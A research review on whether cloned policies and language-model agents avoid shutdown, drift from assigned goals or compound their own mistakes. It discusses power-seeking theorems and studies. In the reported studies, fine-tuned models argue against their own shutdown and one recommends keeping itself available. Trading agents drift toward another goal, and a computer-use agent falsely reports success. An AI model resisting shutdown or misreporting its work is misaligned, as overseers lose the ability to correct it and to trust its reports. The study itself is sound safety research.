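In the arcade game Pac-Man, the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Turner and Tadepalli reduce the game to one choice. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost ends the game, but if he goes right, the player can finish at a cherry or an apple.

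Suppose a player values these three outcomes at 10, 5 and 0, in some order. Death is worth 10 in two of the six possible orders, so a player who picks the best outcome survives in the other four. Any three different numbers give the same result. Whenever death is worth most, swapping its value with the cherry's or the apple's makes survival the better choice.

Turner and Tadepalli extend this to any procedure that takes some parameters, such as the values of the outcomes, and chooses an outcome. They call a procedure retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if rearranging its parameters can turn every choice of A into a choice of B. Suppose n different rearrangements do this and never produce the same new setting twice. Then, among all the rearrangements of any given parameters,

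> number of settings that favor B ≥ n × number of settings that favor A

In the Pac-Man example, A contains only death, B contains the two fruits, and n is 2.

The procedure needn't have a goal. One of their examples has a single parameter, a number from 1 to 6, and chooses death only if the number is 1. It is retargetable, and five of its six settings lead to survival. Their "stubborn" procedure chooses death whatever its parameters are, so it isn't retargetable and the theorem doesn't apply.

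The theorem counts parameter settings and gives no probability for a single trained policy. A player who values death most runs into the ghost every time, even though most other assignments of the same values favor survival. To turn the count into a probability, we would need to know how likely training is to produce each setting.

In reinforcement learning, the parameter is the reward function. Cloning has no reward function, and the nearest equivalent is the choice of demonstrator. Recording a player who prefers apples instead of one who prefers cherries will change what the clone does in the states those players visit. Turner and Tadepalli don't prove that this also changes which outcomes the clone reaches elsewhere. They think their results might extend to other kinds of training, but they analyze only planning and reinforcement learning.

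A procedure must also be able to reach the outcomes in B. Turner and Tadepalli note that DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, couldn't train a policy to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*. No reward outside that room could change where its policies ended up, so DQN wasn't retargetable to the rest of the game. A clone that loses its skills in an unfamiliar state has the same limitation, even if it has a goal in that state.

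Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less concerning, but also less useful in practice, than retargetability over final outcomes. Training that gives each clone a random action to repeat is retargetable only over actions.

### Swapping the reward for shutdown

Training rules out goals that don't fit the agent's experience. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) asked how many of the remaining goals favor keeping options open.

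An agent visits some states in training and not others. A goal is training-compatible if it assigns rewards to all states and makes the agent's actions in the visited ones optimal. In CoinRun, getting the coin and reaching the end of the level are both training-compatible goals.

The agent then enters a new state from which it can't reach any training state. One action shuts it down for good. The others lead to more unvisited states, some of them recurrent, meaning that the agent can keep returning to them forever. No state has a negative reward. The agent collects the reward for shutdown once, but collects a recurrent state's reward at every visit. If γ is the discount rate, the visits to a recurrent state s add up to

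> V = the sum over t = 1, 2, 3, … of γ^(t−1) × P(the agent is in s at step t)

and their total value is V times the reward for s. If γ is high enough, V is greater than 1.

Suppose some compatible goal makes shutdown the best choice. The reward for shutdown, r(off), must then be at least V × r(s), and so larger than r(s). Krakovna and Kramar swap the two rewards. Returning to s now gives V × r(off) and shutting down gives only r(s), so shutdown is no longer the best choice.

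For example, if γ is 0.8 and the agent can stay in s at every step, V is 5. With r(off) = 6 and r(s) = 1, the return is 6 for shutting down and 5 for staying in s. Swapping the two rewards changes these returns to 1 and 30.

The swap affects only unvisited states, so Krakovna and Kramar treat the new goal as equally compatible with training. If n recurrent states have V above 1, there are n such swaps, each producing a different goal. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem then implies that for every compatible goal that favors shutdown, at least n favor avoiding it. Excluding indifferent goals, at least n/(n + 1) of compatible goals favor avoiding shutdown.

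The ban on negative rewards matters because, without it, shutting down can be the best option. Suppose a delivery robot gets 20 points for arriving and loses 1 for every step on the way. On the demonstrated route it should keep going, but once it can't reach the destination, it loses the fewest points by shutting down.

### The count for a clone

Krakovna and Kramar's argument can be adapted to a clone, although they don't do this themselves. A goal is compatible with the recordings if every recorded action is optimal for that goal. This definition suits only very skilled demonstrators, because a single wrong turn in a driver's recordings rules out the driver's own goal.

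Suppose the cloned robot is at the wall and the way back to the demonstrated path is now permanently blocked. It can stay at the wall or go through the hub to one of four end states. That makes five recurrent states, so n is 5 and at least 5/6 of the compatible goals favor staying switched on.

All five states count only if γ is above 1/2, because the end states are two steps away. For a more short-sighted robot, only the wall counts, and the guaranteed share falls to 1/2. For a robot that plans far ahead, 5/6 is a very conservative bound. At γ = 0.99, shutdown is the best choice only if its reward is at least 99 times that of each of the other five outcomes.

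These shares apply to the robot only if it has learned a goal, plans well for it, and acquired it by an even draw from the compatible goals. It must also be unable to reach any training state, which the blocked path guarantees here. The other explanations of its behavior fail some of these conditions:

| Condition | Random actions | Habit of going forward | The demonstrator's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
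| The clone has learned a goal | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| It plans well for that goal | Fails | Fails | Holds if its skills carry over |
| The goal is an even draw from the compatible ones | Fails | Fails | Fails |

If trying to return now leaves the robot where it is, random actions switch it off in half of its runs, while its habit of moving forward never does. If the demonstrator cared only about reaching the goal, all the outcomes the robot can still reach are equally worthless, so it has no reason to avoid shutdown. A human operator might also want it to save its battery or wait for help, but then what it should do depends on those particular wishes and not on how many options it has.

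A clone that has just drifted usually fails the condition about training states because it can still return to them. For example, a car half a meter off center can steer back. Drift also undermines the swap, because the clone's own actions took it from a demonstrated state to the new one, so the demonstrator could have gone there too.

In the numerical example, suppose the demonstrator's goal gives a reward of 2 per step, or 10 in total. Before the swap, leaving the demonstrated path could yield at most 6, so the demonstrator was right to stay on it. After the swap, leaving could yield 30, so the recorded actions are no longer optimal. The new goal is therefore incompatible with the recordings, and the proof fails.

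The 5/6 figure can hold even without the proof. Suppose all seven of the robot's original outcomes have random values and last forever, and the recordings show that the demonstrator's goal is worth the most. Each of the other six outcomes is equally likely to be second best, and five of them keep the robot switched on. But if the path back is open, a far-sighted robot will return to the demonstrator's goal whatever the values of the other six. The prediction that clones keep their options open therefore applies mainly to clones that can't get back.

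### Whether training draws goals evenly

Turner has since rejected the assumption that trained networks learn a randomly chosen compatible goal. In a discussion of Krakovna and Kramar's result, Turner pointed to an agent trained with reinforcement learning to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five squares. In new mazes, the agent tended to go to that corner and sometimes went for the cheese.

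A goal that rewards only the bottom-left square in new mazes would fit the training just as well. If the goal were drawn evenly from all those that fit, the agent's actual behavior would be very unlikely. A goal of reaching a single square in a 25 by 25 maze, for instance, would lie in the top-right block only 4% of the time. Turner had predicted the behavior from a different assumption, that agents develop motivations tied to whatever accompanied reward in training.

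Krakovna replied that the theorem isn't meant to predict where an agent goes. Compatible goals may lead an agent to different places and still mostly lead it to avoid shutdown, and she expected the same of the motivations Turner described. Turner still thought some systems were fairly likely to seek power, but not for the reasons given in the theorem.

Krakovna's reply works only if the learned goal makes some reachable outcome better than shutdown. Suppose the robot has learned to follow a painted line. If it can see a line beyond the hub, it will go there and stay switched on. If there is no line anywhere, it has no reason to prefer the hub to shutdown. The number of clones that avoid shutdown would then depend on what the new surroundings have in common with the recordings, which a count of unvisited states doesn't measure.

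Another participant argued correctly that a policy can be optimal for a reward function without representing one internally, so the theorem doesn't require an explicit goal inside the network. But the forward habit is also optimal for some reward function. If the habit arose because training randomly favored an action, there is no reason to expect all outcomes to be equally likely.

### What counts as a separate outcome

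*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) directs most of its detailed criticism at the earlier theorem of Turner and colleagues about optimal policies, but much of it applies to any argument that counts states. Thorstad's best example replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting argument implies that entering it is the better choice for most goals.

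For the robot, Dreamland could be 20 idle modes that differ only in the color of a light. With five other lasting outcomes, a robot with a random goal would have a 20/25, or 80%, chance of preferring to idle. Thorstad sees a dilemma. If agents would treat the idle modes as more or less the same, counting states doesn't predict their behavior, and the argument that they avoid shutdown fails too. If they would choose to idle, engineers have an easy way to keep them harmless.

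A defender could count only the differences that might matter to a clone's goals. Nothing in the recordings depended on the color of a light, so a clone is unlikely to have learned a preference for blue. But if the clone also can't distinguish the four end states beyond the hub, the guaranteed share falls from 5/6 to 2/3. The theorem can't be used to determine which distinctions the clone has learned.

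Thorstad also objects that such theorems assume very little about the people who design the agents. An agent with a fixed goal doesn't act on the goals it would have had if its rewards had been rearranged. Counting those rearranged goals matters only if the designers or the environment could easily have produced them. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this by excluding goals that don't fit the training. They remain neutral about unvisited states, but engineers can add demonstrations from those states. For example, recordings of operators switching off stuck robots would exclude many of the goals that favor staying on.

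He compares the counting argument to predicting how someone will treat an old lady. The person could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her, and most rearrangements of the correct moral values favor one of the three bad actions. That doesn't make a reasonably decent person likely to do any of them. The comparison is fair for an agent known to have decent values in the situation it faces. But it is still an open question whether a clone's values carry over to a state its demonstrators never visited, so the comparison doesn't show what the clone will do there.

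Thorstad mainly criticizes the claim that AI systems would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity, which is far stronger than the claim that they tend to avoid shutdown. His criticism doesn't count against the weaker claim about clones.

### Caution copied from the demonstrator

Demonstrators also keep their options open, and a clone may be copying them. Operators rarely switch a robot off in the middle of a task. If *stop* never occurs in 10,000 recorded steps, a clone that falls back on the recorded action frequencies in unfamiliar states will almost never stop there either. Every clone trained on these recordings would avoid shutdown without needing a goal.

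Small changes to the recordings could reverse this. Suppose every recording lasts 100 steps and ends with the operator pressing *stop*. A clone that falls back on the recorded action frequencies would have a 1% chance of pressing *stop* at each step, and would switch itself off within 100 steps in about 63% of runs. Its attitude to shutdown would appear to have changed, but only because the operators ended their recordings at a different point.

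Copied caution can also spread to situations the examples don't cover. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes language models fine-tuned on examples in which the model argues against its own shutdown or replacement, citing unfinished work and the context it has built up. The researchers tested the models in 36 conversations about shutdown, replacement, migration, lockout or deactivation.

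In one conversation, the user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, and the model instead recommended keeping itself available during a migration. An AI judge gave this 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, noting that the model clearly advocated for itself but did not refuse or deceive. The conversation was new, but the arguments came from the training examples. A model's caution in a new situation is therefore weak evidence that it did not copy that caution from an example.

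With language models, the source of copied caution may be hard to find. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about misbehaving AI raised them. The effects weakened but persisted after further training. If stories about machines that resist shutdown have a similar effect, a model could learn that resistance from fiction.

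### Evidence from shutdown questions

Searches found no shutdown tests on policies trained only by imitation, although some may exist. The closest evidence comes from language models that were also trained in other ways.

Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 a multiple-choice question about being disconnected. Its answer switched between A and B in almost every sample, which is better explained by noise than by a stable preference for staying on. But they picked the example because its variance was among the highest in the dataset, so it is weak evidence of how Sonnet 4 usually answers such questions.

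*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites earlier questionnaires by Perez and colleagues, in which models expressed a stronger desire to avoid shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback. This suggests that imitation isn't the only source of such answers. In the paper's own test, a small model must choose between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. The paper cautions that choosing KEEP doesn't demonstrate a self-preservation objective.

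Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of imitation itself in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They searched for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers that change a language model's behavior in unexpected ways. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to imitate the answers in each set, then tested it for eight behaviors, including resistance to shutdown.

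A study with human judges used 64 of these datasets, eight for each behavior. About two-thirds of them increased answers that resisted shutdown, and most of those had been designed to produce a different behavior. This looks like the predicted pattern, in which many different kinds of training lead to the same resistance.

Ye and colleagues have a simpler explanation. The original model often answered questions about shutdown with a disclaimer or a standard refusal, and they believe fine-tuning made it more likely to answer them. A model that answers more of these questions can give more answers that count as resistance, whether or not it prefers to stay on. They tested only single replies, the increases were often modest, and some effects disappeared when they repeated the training.

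A direct test on clones would need many separately trained policies, because the theorems concern numbers of goals and a single clone has at most a few. Suppose researchers trained 60 clones of the robot and put each at the wall with the path back blocked. If every clone had a random goal, about 40 would enter the hub and 10 would switch off. If training had instead given each clone one random action to repeat, about 15 would enter the hub and 15 would switch off. In a sample this small, 10 and 15 switching off would be hard to tell apart, so the researchers should count how many enter the hub.

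## What language-model agents do after a run has gone wrong

A language-model agent acts on a text record of what it has seen and done. Researchers can fill that record with mistakes and watch what the agent does next. An agent that pursues its assigned goal should return to the task, one that copies its past behavior should keep making similar mistakes, and one that acts incoherently should do something different on each attempt.

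Behavior cloning can teach a language-model agent to continue a run of mistakes. A writer who has already made several arithmetic mistakes will probably make another, so a model trained to predict text may predict more accurately if it expects more mistakes. Such a history might not even be outside the training distribution. The problem resembles the one Wen and colleagues studied in copycat robots, but a language-model agent's record can contain hundreds of its earlier actions.

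### A trading agent under pressure

Much of the evidence comes from a stock-trading simulation that Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Technical Report*. The agent manages a portfolio for a fictional firm and has tools for buying and selling stocks. Its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the record, gives it one goal, either maximizing profit or minimizing the emissions of the companies it invests in. Stocks that suit one goal don't suit the other. News articles and emails then push the agent toward the other goal without telling it to switch.

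All four 2024 models tested drifted from their goal to some degree. In one version, the agents were prompted to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more they drifted afterwards. They failed to sell old stocks more often than they bought new ones of the wrong kind.

To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the instructions doesn't explain it. They then restored the phase but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of these replies. They conclude that agents drift mainly because they match patterns in their record. However, they call the random-string test only suggestive, because most of its correlations weren't statistically significant. The test is also indirect, because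 an agent that copies gibberish can't use its trading tools and so gets the maximum drift score without having adopted another goal.

In a more direct test, researchers swapped histories between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs that continued its own histories, but it did when continuing histories from GPT-4o mini, a weaker model. The differences were usually too small to be statistically significant.

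### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated this kind of handover with newer models. They score drift at each step as

> drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

An agent scores 0 if all its money is in the right stocks and 1 if all of it is in the wrong stocks. Unspent money counts as half wrong, so an agent that buys nothing scores 0.5.

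The score measures what the agent holds, including what it inherited. Suppose one agent invests the same amount in the wrong stocks every quarter for 30 quarters, and another then takes over. If the new agent invests that amount in only the right stocks every quarter for 10 quarters but sells nothing, and prices don't change, its score is 30/40, or 0.75.

Menon and colleagues first gave each model the goal of maximizing profit and applied pressure for 30 steps. GPT-4o-mini drifted, but GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no drift apart from small fluctuations. The researchers tested the Gemini and Claude models with and without thinking, in which a model writes out its reasoning before acting.

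The newer models then took over after a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and continued for 10 steps with the same goal and the same kind of pressure. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. Qwen3-235B and the non-thinking Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally increased it, so they did more than neglect to sell. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it.

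A related experiment shows that an agent can state a goal and still fail to meet it. GPT-4o-mini spent 32 steps minimizing emissions, as instructed, and 10 more after it should have switched to profit. Other models then took over. Most of them put new money into profitable stocks but kept the old ones, so their holdings still reflected the earlier goal. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within 10 steps. When the emissions phase had lasted only 16 steps, the thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash did so too.

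Some apparent drift may come from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered fully from the first handover only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the model already held. But the other models also had this prompt in the main tests, and several still failed.

Most models' results varied widely between runs after the handover, and Menon and colleagues conclude that small changes in context can decide whether a model recovers. Hägele and colleagues found similar inconsistency, which grew with run length. But the main handover test used a single GPT-4o-mini run, so it can't show whether a different bad history would have affected the same models.

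### One goal or the other

In another test, each model built its own history by pursuing profit for 15 steps. The researchers then edited the system prompt to make minimizing emissions the goal, without announcing the change. In almost every run, the model followed just one of the two goals over the next 10 steps. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to minimizing emissions, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently stayed with profit, either because they missed the change or because they gave more weight to their past behavior.

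This is strong evidence against scatter within a run, but differences between runs can still raise error-incoherence. A model that adopts the new goal in half of its runs scores 0.5, even though it behaves consistently within each run.

To keep pursuing profit, the agent also has to do more than repeat an action, because the available stocks change each quarter and it must work out which of the new ones are profitable. An agent that does this is continuing a pattern, but the pattern is the pursuit of a goal. The habit and goal explanations therefore overlap for language-model agents, which can copy goals as well as actions from their records.

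The non-thinking Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted GPT-4o-mini's drift but switched goals when the prompt changed, so a model that continues a pattern in one setting may not do so in another. How well a model follows the system prompt also doesn't predict whether it recovers. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model outside the GPT-5 family, yet it was one of the models most likely to go wrong after a bad history.

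The handover did much less damage in a simulated emergency room. The agents had to put insured patients first in the queue, while messages and patient deaths put pressure on them to put the sickest first. Only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over from GPT-4o-mini under this pressure. Menon and colleagues suspect that the task's simplicity helped. The agents may also have done better because they could reorder a bad queue at once, whereas bad stocks stay in the portfolio until an agent sells them.

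None of these tests says much about option-keeping, because both goals leave the agent running and able to trade or sort patients later.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models on a task with no competing goals. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 words. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tested, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have done so 86% of the time.

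To test whether a model's earlier mistakes made later ones more likely, the researchers rewrote its past answers to contain a chosen share of errors. They measured accuracy at turn 100, counting an answer as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect after an error-free history, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Making models larger didn't remove this effect.

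Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its history already contains some. It resembles compounding error, but the mistakes don't have to change the task. In their experiment, the next word and its number are the same whatever the history contains. The result is consistent with the models imitating an error-prone speaker, although general confusion could also lower accuracy.

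In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, process a list of records and begin every answer with the number of records so far. In 20 runs of 400 steps, it never miscounted. Serval then added 10 to the count in one of its past answers, from about step 100. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. When each new message included the correct count, it returned to that count within two steps in all 20 runs.

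The model behaved consistently and could use the right number when it had one. Under Sinha and colleagues' scoring, though, its later answers would all be correct, since each adds 1 to the number before. Serval's result therefore shows that a model can carry an earlier mistake forward, but not that the mistake causes it to make new ones. The task also asked the model to carry its count forward, so continuing from the last number was a reasonable way to follow instructions.

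A reminder given only once was less reliable. In a later experiment, irrelevant text before each message made the model miscount. Serval gave it the correct number once, just after the first error. Of the 15 runs with an error, eight recovered for at least five steps, but four of those eight went wrong again later.

### Thinking before answering

When Sinha and colleagues turned on thinking in the Qwen3 models, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models more toward success than toward likely continuations. They also suggest that the models reason afresh at each turn, because the system deletes earlier reasoning from the record. The reasoning traces they inspected didn't refer back to earlier answers.

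Reasoning alone doesn't seem to be enough. Gemma 3 models prompted to reason step by step still made more errors when their history contained more errors. Asking models to check their earlier work gave mixed results, partly because the checks used up the available context and sometimes contained new mistakes. Showing a non-thinking model only its most recent turns helped. This works for a running total, which depends only on the last value and the new number, but an agent on a longer task may need information from the earlier turns.

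Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, because the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. These are rough estimates, since the repetition could have other causes.

### Mistakes the agent doesn't notice

Newer versions of the models in these experiments have since been released. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six computer-use agents, including GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3, on tasks spanning several desktop applications. Each agent took over a failed run up to 25 steps after the mistake that caused the failure, without being warned that anything had gone wrong. The mistakes had occurred naturally in real runs.

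No agent noticed the mistake more than 44.0% of the time at any takeover point, and none completed more than 25.5% of tasks when given three attempts at each. In one case, a user asked for his usual order from a restaurant. Kimi-K3 failed to open the order history at step 3, kept going and wrongly reported success at step 43.

These figures don't show that the agents had abandoned the user's goal, because an agent can pursue the right goal and still build on a mistake it doesn't know about. The median mistake took 17 steps to become apparent, and the agents could see only the last 20 screenshots. The test is also skewed toward hard tasks, because it contains only those that some agent has already failed. The drifted portfolios are better evidence about goals, since the agent can see which stocks it owns.

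### What carries over to clones

Most of these agents, like the reasoning models that Hägele and colleagues tested, were also trained with reinforcement learning, so they aren't pure clones. Their prompts also state the goal. When GPT-5.1 sells the wrong stocks, it is following an instruction that is still in its context, whereas a cloned robot usually has to infer its goal from the demonstrations. The tendency to continue a bad history applies more directly to clones, but only to those that receive their history as input. A driving policy that sees only one camera image at a time can't copy its past mistakes, although it still has to drive from the position they left the car in.

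*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) provides evidence from a case closer to pure imitation. Li and Goyal interrupted a model's reasoning on a problem it could solve, inserted some of its reasoning about a different problem, and checked whether it still solved the original. On math problems that all 15 tested models could solve, Qwen3-1.7B, which had learned to reason by imitating larger models, recovered 98.4% of the time. AM-Thinking-32B, which had the best math scores and had received reinforcement learning itself, recovered only 33.4% of the time. A model's own reinforcement learning is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for it to recover well.

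How often a model recovers also depends on what it imitates. Li and Goyal trained small models on correct solutions from three teachers. Students of AM-Thinking-32B scored about as well as the others on ordinary problems but, like their teacher, recovered less often. The training data contained no wrong answers, so something in the style of the correct solutions must have passed on the weakness.

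The researchers then trained these weaker students with reinforcement learning, once further imitation had stopped helping. Recovery improved by 15.3% to 28.9%, while performance on ordinary problems improved by 5.4% to 7.6%. They suggest that imitation showed the students only successful reasoning, while reinforcement learning also exposed them to failed attempts and rewarded them for recovering.

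Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found a similar pattern in agents. They compared Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning on two tasks, crossing a frozen lake in a grid world and revising a program after seeing test results. From the same starting states, they measured how often the trained version chose the better next action and how often each version finished the task after an error:

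| Measure | Frozen lake | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Trained version acts better in ordinary states | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Trained version acts better just after an error | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Task success after an error, before training | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Task success after an error, after training | 51.3% | 38.5% |

Reinforcement learning helped mainly after mistakes. But the researchers introduced only one mistake, either a move away from the target or a change that made the program fail more tests. The starting model could also already follow instructions. Neither this experiment nor Li and Goyal's gave a model a long history of pursuing the wrong goal.

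A fuller comparison would start with one pretrained model and train it to imitate trading runs in which the agent keeps to its goal. One copy would then get reinforcement learning, and another an equal amount of further imitation training. Each copy would continue the same set of runs that had already drifted from the goal, many times each, with and without thinking. If only the copy with reinforcement learning recovered, there would be little reason to expect imitation alone to teach agents to return to a goal. A third copy, trained with DAgger as some coding agents have been, could show whether expert corrections have the same effect as rewards.

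If every demonstrator maximized profit, the researchers could also leave the goal out of the prompt. If a copy still sold the wrong stocks, it must be getting its goal from the demonstrations, as a cloned robot would.

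## What expert corrections on the learner's own states change

A clone has no examples of what to do after it drifts into states its demonstrator never visited. One remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), is to let the clone drift, ask the demonstrator what it should have done in each state it reached, and train on the answers. A clone that recovers after such training may have learned what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, or may only have learned more actions to copy.

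### DAgger step by step

DAgger begins with ordinary cloning. The demonstrator performs the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings. Each later round i has four steps:

1. Run a mixture of the demonstrator and the current clone. At every step the demonstrator chooses the action with probability β_i, and otherwise the clone does.
2. Ask the demonstrator for the right action in every state the run reached, including the states where the clone acted.
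3. Add these states and actions to the data from all earlier rounds.
4. Train a new clone on the whole collection.

Ross and colleagues typically set β to 1 in the first round, giving the demonstrator full control, and lower it afterwards. In the simplest version, β drops to 0 after the first round, so the clone makes every choice and the demonstrator only supplies labels. Lowering β more slowly keeps poor early clones from filling the data with states that a better clone would never visit. After the last round, the engineers keep whichever clone does best in validation.

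Keeping the data from earlier rounds also matters, because once a clone stops making a mistake, its runs no longer contain the states that follow it. A clone trained only on the latest round could forget how to recover from the mistake and then start making it again.

The guarantee comes from the theory of online learning. In each round, the loss is the current clone's error on the states that round's run reaches. For suitable losses, retraining on all the data so far is a *no-regret* method. Over many rounds, its average loss comes close to ε_N, the average loss of the single policy that would have done best on the states from all N rounds. At least one clone in the series must do as well as the average, so that clone has an error of about ε_N on *its own* states, not the demonstrator's. If the number of rounds is roughly u × T or more, then

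> J(best clone) ≤ J(demonstrator) + uTε_N + a constant

where u is again the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator then takes over. For a 100-step run with u = 3 and ε_N = 0.01, the first extra term is 3. The worst-case bound for plain cloning at the same error rate is 100.

This improvement depends on the demonstrator being able to recover from the clone's mistakes. If one wrong turn takes a car over a cliff, u can be as large as T and the bound is no better than before. ε_N can also be much larger than the error on the original demonstrations, because one policy must also fit the recoveries. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which is possible with simple linear controllers but generally not with neural networks.

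### Two video games

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. A human player supplied the correct steering for each image. The clone was a linear controller that steered five times a second from a picture shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each round added one lap of training data, or about 1,000 images.

The clone trained only on the player's own laps didn't improve with more laps, because they were nearly alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. With an earlier method, which also collected labels on the learner's states but chose randomly among its past policies, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

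The second game was *Super Mario Bros.*, where the demonstrator was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate future moves exactly. The clone's input was only features of the screen and its recent actions. The uncorrected clone often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped from some distance away, so no recording showed what to do when Mario was already touching the obstacle. The DAgger clones reached such states in training, where the planner labeled them, and eventually learned to get free.

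After 20 rounds of 5,000 examples each, the simplest version of DAgger covered an average of 2,980 units, and a version that halved β each round covered 3,030. Both averages fell well short of the full stage length of about 4,200 to 4,300 units. Some error was probably unavoidable for a linear controller copying a planner that had more information. Ross and colleagues suggest that the simplest version did slightly worse because it collected too many nearly identical examples of Mario stuck in one place.

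Standing against an obstacle looks more like a habit or a default than like noise, but the controller was deterministic, so no random action could have freed it. The evidence for the remedy is clearer, since expert labels for the stuck positions helped and more recordings of good play didn't.

### Coding agents

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied the same procedure to language models that fix software bugs. The teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 coding model, and the students had 4 and 8 billion parameters. At every turn, the teacher or the student was picked at random to act, and the teacher labeled the turn in both cases. The teacher took a smaller share of the turns as training progressed.

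On 466 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the 4B student solved 11.2% before training, 22.9% after plain cloning and 27.3% after DAgger. The 8B student solved 23.4% after cloning and 29.8% after DAgger. DAgger's gain over cloning at 4B is only about 20 problems, so chance could account for some of it, but the larger gain at 8B makes the improvement more convincing. The cloned models also had the advantage of training only on runs that passed the tests.

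Li and colleagues then measured how far each 4B student differed from the teacher in states the student had reached by itself. Their measure, the reverse KL divergence, averages log(student's probability / teacher's probability) over the text the student writes. It is 0 if the two models always assign the same probabilities. With plain cloning, it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training on the teacher's runs continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. The rise under plain cloning is direct evidence of covariate shift, because the student was becoming less like its teacher in the states it reached by itself.

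An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.7, assigned one cause to every failed run. Converted from percentages to approximate numbers of runs, the results for the 4B students are:

| Outcome on 466 problems | Plain cloning | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 107 | 127 |
| Submitted a wrong solution | 194 | 212 |
| Changed the wrong file | 83 | 65 |
| Syntax or runtime error | 71 | 52 |
| Submitted nothing | 11 | 10 |

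DAgger mainly reduced broken code and edits to the wrong file. The number of wrong solutions went up, perhaps because some attempts that would have failed earlier now got as far as code that runs but is incorrect.

Li and colleagues also divide the runs that ended without a submission by cause. Repetitive loops account for 30.5% of them after cloning and 22.7% after DAgger, while running out of context accounts for 55.1% and 57.5%. Each model had only about ten such runs, so the apparent drop in loops amounts to roughly one run. That is too little evidence to conclude that DAgger cures looping or that context length is the main problem left after DAgger. Plain cloning had already cut the share of runs without a submission from 47.9% to 2.4%.

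Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, use longer corrections. Their student starts a task, and an expert model takes over at a random turn within the first 30 and finishes it. They keep the run only if the final code passes its tests, and they train the student only on the expert's turns. DAgger's guarantee doesn't carry over, because the expert's choices determine which states are visited after the switch.

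Lauffer and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter student initially solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Training on another 3,000 full demonstrations from the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raised this to 36.0%. Training instead on a smaller mixture of 961 full demonstrations and 961 takeovers, in which the expert continued from a state the student had reached, raised it to 39.0%. Nearly all the benefit disappeared when they also trained on the student's own turns before each takeover.

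They also measured drift in students that had already learned from the expert's demonstrations. They converted each run's history into a vector and measured the distance between the students' vectors and the expert's. In 50 runs on each of ten problems, the distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising.

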